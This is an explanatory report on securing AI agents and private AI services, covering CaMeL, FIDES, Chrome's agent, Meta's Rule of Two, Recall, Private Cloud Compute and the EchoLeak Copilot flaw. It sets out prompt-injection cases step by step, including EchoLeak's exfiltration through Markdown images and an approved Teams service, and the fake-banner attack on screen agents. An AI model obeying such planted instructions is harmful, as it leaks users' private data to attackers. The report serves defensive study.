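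Some of the drop in completed tasks comes from the tasks rather than the design. A banking task may require the agent to read a file and pay whoever it names, which a careful policy forbids, so the benchmark counts a correct refusal as a failure. Garby and colleagues let their own agent mark chosen untrusted values as trusted, through an explicit step that a developer can audit. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both of those runs, the user had told the agent to follow a file's payment instructions.

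None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5 percent for similar attacks, and it doesn't show which protection stopped them. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairings of banking tasks and attacks and found that in 97, the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve. The fixed plan should stop those by itself. Only the other 47 tested the policies, so a large number of blocked attacks can make the policies look better tested than they are.

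There is less direct evidence than one might expect on whether such designs also do better against adaptive attackers. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty (2026) reports a result consistent with the idea that fixed rules outside the model are harder to attack than detection inside it, but doesn't claim to have established this. The argument for control-flow integrity rests mainly on how the system works, and tests are most useful for finding where the implementation fails or the conditions it depends on don't hold.

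### Several agents, whole screens and earlier checks

Peters-Gill and colleagues found one such failure in systems where agents give work to other agents. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the applicants' details, which included a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator put the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan. The data went to the attacker even though each agent ran CaMeL correctly.

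Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0 percent with multi-CaMeL. That last small difference matters because separate CaMeL agents have a known hole that an attacker could exploit repeatedly. Multi-CaMeL makes the agents less useful, but only modestly so with the strongest models.

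CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the privileged model must plan without looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

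An attacker can exploit the branches in an agent's plan. Foerster and colleagues, who include two of CaMeL's authors, put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click at certain coordinates might close a banner or delete a file, depending on what is there. The researchers tested cross-checks between the screenshot, the page's code and a second model, but they expect any such defence to be probabilistic. The design still guarantees that an attacker can't add new actions to the plan.

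CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, by which time the program may have done a lot of work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) runs some of these checks earlier. It converts the program into a model of all its possible paths and checks those paths before any tool runs. With a rule against untrusted recipients, the program for sending the notes would fail before the interpreter opened the document. The software then describes the failure to the privileged model, which can write a new plan, perhaps one that takes the address from the user's contacts. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

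### FIDES and tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A plan written in advance works poorly when the right actions depend on the data. If the user says "do today's tasks in my to-do list", the planner can't select the right tools until the list has been read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner work one step at a time but hides untrusted text from it. The software stores the text under a variable name, and the planner can pass that name to a tool without seeing the contents.

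Each piece of data has a label showing whether it is trusted and who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The basic policies allow the agent to take a consequential action only on the basis of trusted data, and to send information only to people allowed to read it.

FIDES can let untrusted text affect the plan safely by limiting how much of it reaches the planner. For the request "if one of these emails proposes a meeting, add it to my calendar", a quarantined model can answer only yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. A second query extracts the meeting's details and passes them straight to the calendar. The attacker can still create a false appointment but can't make the agent forward the user's mail.

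Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with policy checks. AgentDojo's scorer counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers examined them and judged that they were not real attacks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

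| Agent | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, policy checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers stress that FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average than an ordinary agent with the same policies. But a customer moving from an unprotected agent would see the average completion rate fall from 84 to 50 percent. The loss was smaller with a better model. OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's score in the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent because it made fewer mistakes with the variables. The tests left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers, which few AgentDojo tasks need, so they don't show how well that restriction works.

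FIDES has gaps similar to CaMeL's. Its confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer could infer from the order or timing of tool calls. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because a stronger one would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read private data.

### Chrome's agent

Google has used some of these ideas in a product. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how the company protects an agent that browses and acts on websites for the user. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the agent's main planner reads web pages. Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, accepts that this exposes the planner to prompt injection, and the design limits the planner in several ways.

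The User Alignment Critic is a separate model that approves or rejects each action the planner proposes, depending on whether it serves the user's goal. It sees information about the action but not the page, so instructions on a page can't reach it directly. After a rejection, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Parker says CaMeL and the two-model pattern partly inspired the critic. But the critic is still a language model making a judgement, so its error rate has to be measured.

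Another layer limits the websites the agent can use. Browsers already stop one site from reading another's data, but an agent logged in to several sites could carry data between them. For each task, the design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A check that doesn't see web content decides which sites are relevant, and the browser can then withhold everything else from the agent, including advertisements from unrelated sites. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act and did not yet have the separate limit on reading. Ordinary code also restricts the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, because a made-up address could contain private data.

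The agent must also get the user's permission before visiting sites on a fixed sensitive list, such as banks and medical services, and before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't see. Parker says it "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. This safeguard is weaker because software first has to recognise the action as consequential. A separate classifier checks every page for injections.

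These layers should work fairly well against an injection that sends the agent to an unrelated site. Suppose a product review contains an instruction to open the user's bank and transfer money. The critic should reject the action, and the bank shouldn't be on the list for a shopping task. If both checks failed, the fixed list of sensitive sites would still trigger a confirmation.

The changed address is much harder for Chrome's agent to handle. If the user asks it to email notes to the address on a web page, and an attacker has changed that address, the planner will propose sending the notes to the attacker. The critic can't detect the change, and the proposal matches the user's request. The webmail site has to be on the list of allowed sites because the task requires it. The confirmation before sending may be the only remaining protection, and Microsoft's red team often bypassed steps of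 this kind. A CaMeL policy could block the email because CaMeL tracks where the address came from.

Google tests the design with automated attacks on sandboxed websites and uses the success rates to judge engineering changes. It also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches of the security boundaries. But Parker doesn't report the success rates, how often the critic blocks legitimate actions, or how many tasks the agent completes with and without the protections. People outside Google therefore can't tell how much the protections reduce the agent's usefulness, though Parker expects to tune the checks to reduce "unnecessary friction".

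### Meta's Rule of Two and what has reached products

CaMeL and FIDES need new software that tracks data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a rule they can apply to a design on paper. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
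- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The invented email assistant and the agent that sends the notes both have all three. The email assistant's developer could limit it to mail from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could browse the internet without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

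The rule is easy to apply but coarse because it treats a session as a whole, while CaMeL can allow one email and block another in the same session depending on where the recipient's address came from. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, and that the rule doesn't cover lesser harms such as false information in an answer. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that run in the background with nobody there to approve their actions. It reports no tests of how much harm the rule prevents or how many tasks it rules out.

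Of the designs compared here, Chrome's is the one most clearly built into a product. Google also presents auto browse, a Chrome feature that automates tasks, to business customers. No commercial product is confirmed to have run CaMeL or FIDES by late 2026, though both have published code and benchmark results. Chrome's critic borrows from CaMeL but omits its main restriction, that the planner never reads untrusted text. Meta recommends its rule to developers, but its worked examples use hypothetical agents.

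The AgentDojo results suggest why. A company selling a general-purpose agent would struggle to accept one that fails half its tasks, even if many of those failures are correct refusals. Strict designs fit narrow products better. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice, and the agent then sends the matching files. This restriction takes little away from the product, and at worst the model mistakes a malicious file for an invoice.

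## Windows Recall and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

CaMeL and Chrome's agent limit what a deceived model can do. AI features that collect very private data also need to keep unauthorized people from reading it. Microsoft's Recall keeps a searchable record of what appears on a PC's screen. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs on remote servers, and those requests may contain emails and notes. Microsoft redesigned Recall after outsiders inspected it, while Apple planned PCC for outside inspection from the start.

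### What the first version of Recall exposed

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computer with a chip that runs AI models locally. Recall takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds and analyses it on the PC, so that users can later search for a slide or web page they half remember. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the snapshots stay on the PC, and the company doesn't receive them or train AI on them.

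Local storage avoids the risk of a breach at Microsoft, but malware on the PC can still reach the data. Recall stored the text from its snapshots in a single database file. Willison (2024) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who ran a common infostealer (malware that copies valuable data) on a PC with Recall. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the Recall data had been stolen. Infostealers already took passwords and files, and Recall also gave them a record of past activity, which could include messages the user had since deleted.

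Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* adds that an intruder without administrator access could get any user's screenshots on a PC, and that Recall removed little or no sensitive information from them. In early June a free tool called TotalRecall made the whole database easy to search. Brinkmann (2024) pointed out in *TotalRecall* that Recall was on by default at the time and that users could switch it off only after setting up the computer.

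This design was at odds with Microsoft's commitments. On 3 May, 17 days before it announced Recall, the company had declared security its top priority under its Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft describes this work as "secure by design and secure by default", terms that CISA also uses. A feature that records the screen unless the user objects is hard to call secure by default. Microsoft had described the snapshots as encrypted, but it announced only in June that it had encrypted the search index. Its June posts describe internal tests of how people used Recall and mention no attempt to attack it. A threat model that included malware running under the user's own account would have revealed the main fault, and infostealers are common enough that any threat model for Recall should include them.

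On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would also need Windows Hello, which signs people in by face, fingerprint or PIN, and Recall would decrypt snapshots only after they had signed in. Microsoft still planned to release the preview on 18 June, but on 13 June it decided to offer Recall first to Windows Insiders instead, people who volunteer to try unfinished versions of Windows. On 31 October it announced another delay. The redesigned version came out in April 2025, according to RubicOnline. The researchers therefore found the faults before Recall reached ordinary customers.

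### The redesign and the way around it

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design. Recall now decrypts and searches snapshots inside an enclave, a region of memory that even the Windows kernel and administrators can't read. The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, enforces this isolation. Each snapshot has its own encryption key, which a security chip in the PC protects and which only the enclave can use. A search works like this:

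1. The user opens Recall and signs in with Windows Hello.
2. The enclave checks the authorisation, decrypts the data it needs and runs the search.
3. It passes the requested results to the programs that display them.
4. The authorisation expires after a time, and limits on repeated requests make it harder to extract data in bulk.

Recall also filters out passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers by default, though Microsoft claims only that this reduces how many are stored. Users can remove the feature. According to the security firm Assured, Recall stays off on business computers until an administrator allows it and the user opts in. Microsoft's security engineers spent months reviewing and attacking the new design, and an outside firm did a separate review and penetration test. In its post, Microsoft doesn't name the firm or report what either group found.

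Making Recall opt-in protects the PC's owner but not the people who write to them. Someone who sends a private message can't tell whether the recipient's computer is recording it. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its window (Schneier, 2025, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*). Each app's developer has to add such a block, or the user has to exclude the app.

In spring 2026 Alexander Hagenah, who wrote TotalRecall, released a new version that gets around the redesign. He attacked AIXHost.exe, the program that displays the Recall timeline. AIXHost.exe runs outside the enclave, and Windows doesn't stop other programs under the same user account from inserting code into it. Hagenah didn't break the encryption or the enclave, which he called "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

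The new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, needs no administrator rights. It inserts its code into AIXHost.exe and waits for the user to open Recall and sign in. It can then copy the screenshots, text and other details that Recall sends for display, and continue after the user closes Recall, according to Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*. Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws* reports that the tool can also get the most recent cached snapshot without any sign-in.

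Microsoft doesn't consider this a vulnerability. PC Gamer's case for that view is that the tool only makes Windows do things it already does, and that a full fix would probably mean changing the foundations of the operating system. Malware running as the user can usually read whatever the user can read. The redesign also helps, because malware that could once copy the database at any time now generally has to wait until the user signs in to Recall.

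However, Microsoft had written that the sign-in timeout "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with a user's authentication, and TotalRecall Reloaded rides along in almost exactly that way. Microsoft's design document classes Recall's display software as untrusted, yet the enclave has to send it decrypted data to show the user anything. Microsoft gave extra protection to the background service that receives the enclave's results, but not to the program that displays them. Giving that program similar protection wouldn't stop all malware, but it would block the easiest route. Until Microsoft does so, customers should assume that malware already on the PC can read what Recall displays, and perhaps much of the history behind it.

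### How an iPhone checks a server

Apple's phones handle simple AI requests themselves and send harder ones to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). An encrypted messaging service can pass on messages without being able to read them, but Apple's servers have to process requests unencrypted to answer them. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) explains that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is far too slow for large language models.

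Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for those servers:

- **Stateless computation:** a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical controls enforce the privacy promises, so that they don't depend on staff following a policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's engineers have no way to bypass the protections, even during an outage.
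- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't go after one person's data without attacking the whole system, which is more likely to attract notice.
- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run that same software.

The last requirement depends on attestation, in which a computer's hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running. The process has these steps:

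1. Apple prepares a release of the server software and calculates its measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
2. Apple enters the measurements in a public log. The log is append-only, so nobody can remove or change an old entry without others being able to detect it.
3. Each server measures the software it loads. Its security hardware signs the result with a key that Apple certified after inspecting the machine.
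4. When a user makes a request, the phone receives a short list of available servers. It checks their certificates and compares their signed measurements with the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.
6. One of those servers decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

If someone installed server software that secretly saved requests, its measurements wouldn't match the log and phones wouldn't send it any data. Apple controls both the log and the servers, so it could add that software to the log, but this would leave a permanent public record. Apple has also promised to publish every release within 90 days of logging it, so a harmful release could run for weeks before any outsider could examine it. The log makes cheating much easier to detect, but a phone can confirm only that Apple listed the software, not that anyone has checked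 it.

Other parts of the design limit what an attacker could learn from a compromised server. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple, and each request carries a credential that proves the device may use the service without identifying its owner. Only a few servers can read each request. If Apple had 1,000 servers and a phone encrypted its request for ten chosen at random, an attacker who compromised one server could read at most about 1 percent of requests and couldn't choose whose. These numbers are hypothetical because Apple doesn't give the real ones. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose log, and they discard the encryption keys for their storage each time they restart.

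### What researchers can inspect and what they found

Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers early access to PCC and later opened its research tools to everyone. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment that runs the server software on a Mac with only minor changes. Researchers can download each release, check the log, and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple also published a security guide and the source code of some important components.

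Apple pays up to $1 million for an attack that lets an outsider run any code with any permissions on its Private Cloud Compute servers. It offers up to $250,000 for remote access to a user's request data and up to $50,000 for an accidental data leak caused by a configuration fault. Apple pays only when a researcher finds and proves a fault, so the bounty doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine a particular release.

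For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices. They found that the software uses PCC's published protocol, but the servers were less strict than Apple's documents suggested. PCC uses two kinds of token. A long-term token proves that a device may use the service, and the device exchanges it for a supply of one-time tokens, each meant to authorize one request. Apple signs both kinds without seeing their contents, so it shouldn't be able to connect a token to the person who received it.

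| What Apple's documents, source code or names imply | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| A one-time token works once | They could use the same token between two and five times |
| The service checks that a one-time token came from the device's long-term token | Tokens from another Mac worked in every combination they tried |
| The server checks the signature on the long-term token | The server accepted a token whose signature they had replaced with zeros |

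The researchers also found that an extra value stored with each one-time token links it to the long-term token. Anyone who has this value and both tokens can tell which requests came from the same device, and a series of linked requests could identify someone even if no single request would. According to Apple's source code, the server that handles the request receives all three. Apple doesn't give all three to anyone else, so an attacker would first have to compromise that server.

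None of these faults let the researchers read another person's data. Most of them weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how much. Dittmar and colleagues reported the faults to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple responded by clarifying its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

The missing signature check has wider significance because it appears in the source code that Apple published. Attestation covers the compiled program that a server runs, but Apple's builds aren't reproducible, so outsiders can't compile the source code and confirm that they get the same program. Apple also releases only part of the source. Researchers can still inspect PCC by working backwards from the compiled program, but this is slow and takes specialist skill. This team found discrepancies that Apple's own checks had either missed or allowed.

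Users also have little control over when Apple's AI features use PCC. In tests on macOS 15.4, proofreading ran on the computer, while summarising text and drafting email replies used PCC servers. Apple's software selects where each task runs without notifying the user at the time, and Dittmar and colleagues found no setting that restricts the features to local models.

### The move to Google's data centres

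In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to servers it doesn't own. It had built its latest models using the technology behind Google's Gemini, and the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use, now run on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the five requirements haven't changed and that Apple devices will still trust only software Apple has approved. Apple also continues to run PCC on its own hardware.

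The new version relies on confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that the owner of the machine can't read it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Intel processors and Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide this isolation, while Google's Titan chip checks the hardware and the startup process. As a further safeguard, Apple extends its transparency rules to the software beneath the isolated program, and Apple and Google built an open-source version of that software for outsiders to inspect.

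Apple used to control both the hardware and the data centre, but now depends on several other companies. To guard against tampered servers, it keeps an append-only record of every Google Cloud machine in PCC. For components that could leak user data, attestation requires evidence from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who compromised one vendor's chip would still have to defeat another's. This is a sensible response to the new risk, but it makes the system more complicated for researchers to check.

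Apple also wrote that the Google Cloud version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during its summer preview. It didn't specify in the announcement which protections were missing at first. Dittmar and colleagues finished their tests in March 2026, so their results cover the earlier version. Apple has promised to publish all the programs for the new version and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, which could make testing easier than using a simulation on a Mac.

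### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It lets Gemini models in the cloud handle private data from Google's phones. According to TechInformed, the first uses were Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on the Pixel 10, and summaries in the Recorder app. The service keeps inputs and results only as long as necessary to complete a request, as InfoQ (2025) reports, and relays run by other companies hide the user's IP address.

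Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. The review took 100 person-days, including 15 for the public report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025). The report explains a major difference from Apple's design. An iPhone itself compares a server's measurements with the public log. In Google's system, the phone relies on Google to check the servers. It encrypts data for a key that Google holds, and a central Google system called Borg Prime checks the servers' attestations before they may use the key.

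| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's software before it can read a request | The user's device, using a public log | Google's Borg Prime |
| What the public can inspect | Compiled server software, some source code and a research environment | Hashes of the server programs and some open-source components |
| Who can test it | Any researcher, with rewards for faults | Google and auditors to whom it gives internal access |

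Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of data reaching outsiders or a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still extract it. For example, it could have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copied the data elsewhere. They think some power of this kind is unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware that processes unencrypted data could add a hidden way to extract it. Apple's customers have to trust Apple's hardware for the same reason. But Apple's public log would make a change to the software much harder to hide, so its design gives outsiders considerably better evidence.

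The reviewers recorded 11 findings, of which three were medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium-risk issues could let an attacker overload the system. The third could let someone at Google use timing to guess who sent a request. If only one person contacts the service at 3:02 a.m. and one request reaches the model a moment later, anyone there who could see both events could connect them, even though neither record names the sender. Google replied that the number of users makes such matches difficult, and the reviewers understood that Google was working on a further fix.

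The review left out the phone apps and the AMD technology that isolates the servers. Some conclusions depended on what Google chose to show. The reviewers couldn't test the crash-reporting systems directly, so Google staff demonstrated over a shared screen that a crash didn't save the contents of memory. The reviewers only lightly examined the more than 370 connections to other Google services. Google planned to let outside experts inspect its attestation evidence in later releases and to widen access to its code and programs.

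### What attestation can't show

Suppose a user asks an assistant on PCC to summarise an email in which a stranger has hidden instructions to invent a payment deadline. The phone verifies the server and encrypts the email. The server runs exactly the software in the log, but the model follows the hidden instructions and gives the user a false summary. The server then deletes everything. The attack has worked even though Apple has met all five of its requirements. If the model can also call tools, hidden instructions might make it send a message or change a file unless policies like CaMeL's prevent it.

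Deletion may even make such attacks harder to study. The invented email assistant's operators kept logs to notice a run of suspicious tool calls, but a vendor that keeps no personal data can't search old requests for an injection that someone discovers later. It has to rely more on tests before release and on reports from users. Deletion is probably still worthwhile for data this private.

The published tools give outsiders little help with testing the model. PCC's research environment runs demonstration models, and Apple offers no public way to send arbitrary questions to the real one. Dittmar and colleagues had to switch off important security features on a Mac to do so. When they gave the model a personality test, it tended to agree with every statement, even contradictory ones. In another test, they made it choose between identical CVs under different names, and it always picked the first.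 That showed no racial bias, but it would be an unfair way to hire people. A phone's check of the server's software would have detected neither problem.

The researchers also found that earlier requests didn't affect the model's answers. This is consistent with the servers keeping nothing, but a server could also store requests without using them in later answers. Behavioural tests are therefore weak evidence of privacy, and attestation is equally weak evidence of how the model behaves.

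These protections also do not cover the answer once PCC has sent it to the user's phone or computer. Malware there could read it, just as TotalRecall Reloaded reads what Recall displays.

Private computing can still help with testing model behaviour. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment. A model that has already seen the questions can get a misleading score, and keeping the benchmarks confidential reduces that risk.

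## EchoLeak and the faults found after release

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, told Microsoft that a stranger could steal a company's private data by sending one email to an employee. The fault was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study based on Aim's findings. Microsoft and Aim made the fault public on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft repaired it. Aim named it EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

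### What an outsider could take

When someone asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, then passes the relevant text to a language model. In Aim's own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains that an attacker could obtain anything in that text, along with the chat history and details such as the names of the user and the organisation, but couldn't browse the company's files at will. For example, if an employee asked about a planned takeover, and Copilot retrieved both the takeover documents and the attacker's email, the email could make the model pick out the most sensitive details and leak them.

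In a "zero-click" attack, the victim doesn't have to open a link or a file. In EchoLeak, the browser sent the data automatically when it displayed Copilot's answer. The victim did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email, but this offers little protection when people use the assistant all day. Aim also made retrieval likelier by writing a long email that touched on many workplace topics. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but Aim's technical report ties the leak to a user's question.

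Microsoft rated the fault critical and scored it 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerability severity. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, also gives NIST's score of 7.5, which counts as high. Microsoft and NIST agreed that an attacker needed no account and no help from the victim, and could do serious damage to confidentiality. Only Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one security zone into another and could alter some data. Changing only the judgement about zones would raise NIST's score to 8.6.

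Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and three days after the announcement CISA recorded no known exploitation. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, also said there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because Microsoft probably holds most of the useful records and didn't say in its statement what it had searched. Victims would have had little to report, because the only visible sign might have been a broken image.

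### Where the protections failed

A trust boundary is a point where something from a less trusted source, such as a stranger's email, enters a more trusted part of a system. EchoLeak crossed several in succession. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025), published the month after the disclosure, describes four kinds of protection: marking untrusted text, detecting injections, blocking known ways for data to leave, and asking for the user's consent. The post doesn't mention EchoLeak, but most of these protections correspond to a step in the attack.

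| Step in the attack | Protection meant to stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email reaches the model | A classifier that detects injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| The model follows the email and picks out private data | Marking of untrusted text | The model obeyed; it is unclear whether Copilot used marking at the time |
| Copilot's answer carries the data in an outside link or image | A filter that removes outside links and images | The filter recognised only some ways of writing them |
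| The browser fetches the image | A list of approved sites for images | A Teams service on the list would pass the request to an outside address |
| The user checks where the answer came from | References to the sources Copilot used | The model left out the email, as the attacker had instructed |

The classifier's task was the hardest. Ravia points out that good collections of real injections are scarce, so developers have little to train a detector on. Ordinary business mail also contains many instructions, such as a manager's request for last quarter's figures, and a detector strict enough to stop every disguised attack would block many of these messages.

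Microsoft marks untrusted text with Spotlighting, which can place markers throughout the text, put symbols around it or encode it. Google tested the first method, among other defences, on Gemini 2.0, and it helped only slightly. Spotlighting might therefore not have stopped EchoLeak even if Copilot had used it.

Microsoft calls both of these defences probabilistic, because they reduce the chance of a successful attack without ruling it out. Where it can, it prefers deterministic defences, which can guarantee that "a particular attack will not succeed". But EchoLeak got past two fixed rules, the link filter and the list of approved sites. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, which allows several ways to write the same link, and the filter didn't cover them all. The browser enforced the list of sites correctly, but the list included Microsoft services, so Aim searched those for one that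 would contact an outside server. It first found a route through SharePoint that required the victim to accept an invitation, then one through Teams that required no action from the victim.

EchoLeak did not trigger a request for user consent. In Microsoft's example of such consent, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. EchoLeak required only that an answer appear on the screen, so the user had no action to approve.

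Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Those products all combined private data, text from strangers and a way for data to get out, much like the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Copilot could leak data by displaying an image, though a designer might easily have thought it had no way to send data out, since it couldn't send email on its own.

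Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found more security problems in May before completing the repair. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss told Goldman that five months was at the very high end for such a repair, partly because it took time to bring in the right Microsoft teams and explain a new kind of fault to them.

The public record doesn't explain what Microsoft changed, but Reddy and Gujral report that the company began to strip certain links and images from incoming content and added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Keeping those messages out removes the attacker's route to the model, but it also stops Copilot from summarising a customer's email when the user wants it to. Gruss thinks a lasting fix needs a clearer separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, which designs such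 as CaMeL attempt.

### When two filters miss the same attacks

Defence in depth works best when the protections fail for different reasons. Suppose engineers test two filters, A and B, on 1,000 attack emails, and each filter misses 100 of them, or 10 percent. The share that gets past both is

share that A misses × share of A's misses that B also misses

If the misses are independent, B also misses 10 percent of the 100 emails that got past A, so ten emails get through, or 1 percent of the total. If B misses half of what A missed, 5 percent get through. If the two filters miss exactly the same emails, all 100 get through, or 10 percent. A third independent filter with the same miss rate would cut the 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but a third filter that missed the same emails as the other two would leave the rate at 10 percent.

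Each filter scores 90 percent in all of these cases, so engineers can't tell from the separate scores how well the two work together. They have to run filter B on the emails that got past filter A and count how many it stops.

Copilot's protections had at least two dependencies of this kind. One filter removed both links and images, so a gap in how it handled Markdown let data out through either. The model that was following the attacker's instructions also produced the references that might have revealed the attacker's email, so that safeguard failed too.

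In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced another layer of defence in its security product Defender for Office 365, which looks for injections in email and automatically quarantines those it detects with high confidence. It is on by default, but only for customers with Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 subscriptions, so it falls short of CISA's standard that important protections come at no extra charge. It may also share a weakness with Copilot's own classifier. Both have to recognise an injection from its text, and neither is likely to detect one with high confidence in an email disguised as office business. A rule that stops data from leaving fails for different reasons, so it probably adds more protection than another detector.

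### How outsiders report faults

Aim followed coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a fault privately, the vendor repairs it, and the details come out afterwards. This kept the method from criminals while Copilot was vulnerable, but customers went on using Copilot for months without knowing the risk. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration left most organisations at risk, which suggests that some were safer. Customers could at least have switched Copilot off if they had known about the risk.

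Vendors also pay for reports through bug bounties. In February 2025 Microsoft (2025) added its severity scale for online services to its Copilot bounty, which already used a scale for AI systems. EchoLeak would be hard to judge on either scale alone, because it combined a prompt injection with conventional web faults. Microsoft's May 2026 rules for the Copilot bounty offered up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", in which an attacker manipulates how a model responds, and nothing for the lowest level of severity. A separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot paid between $250 and $30,000, but Microsoft ran it for only a month in early 2026 and limited it to participants in a live hacking event.

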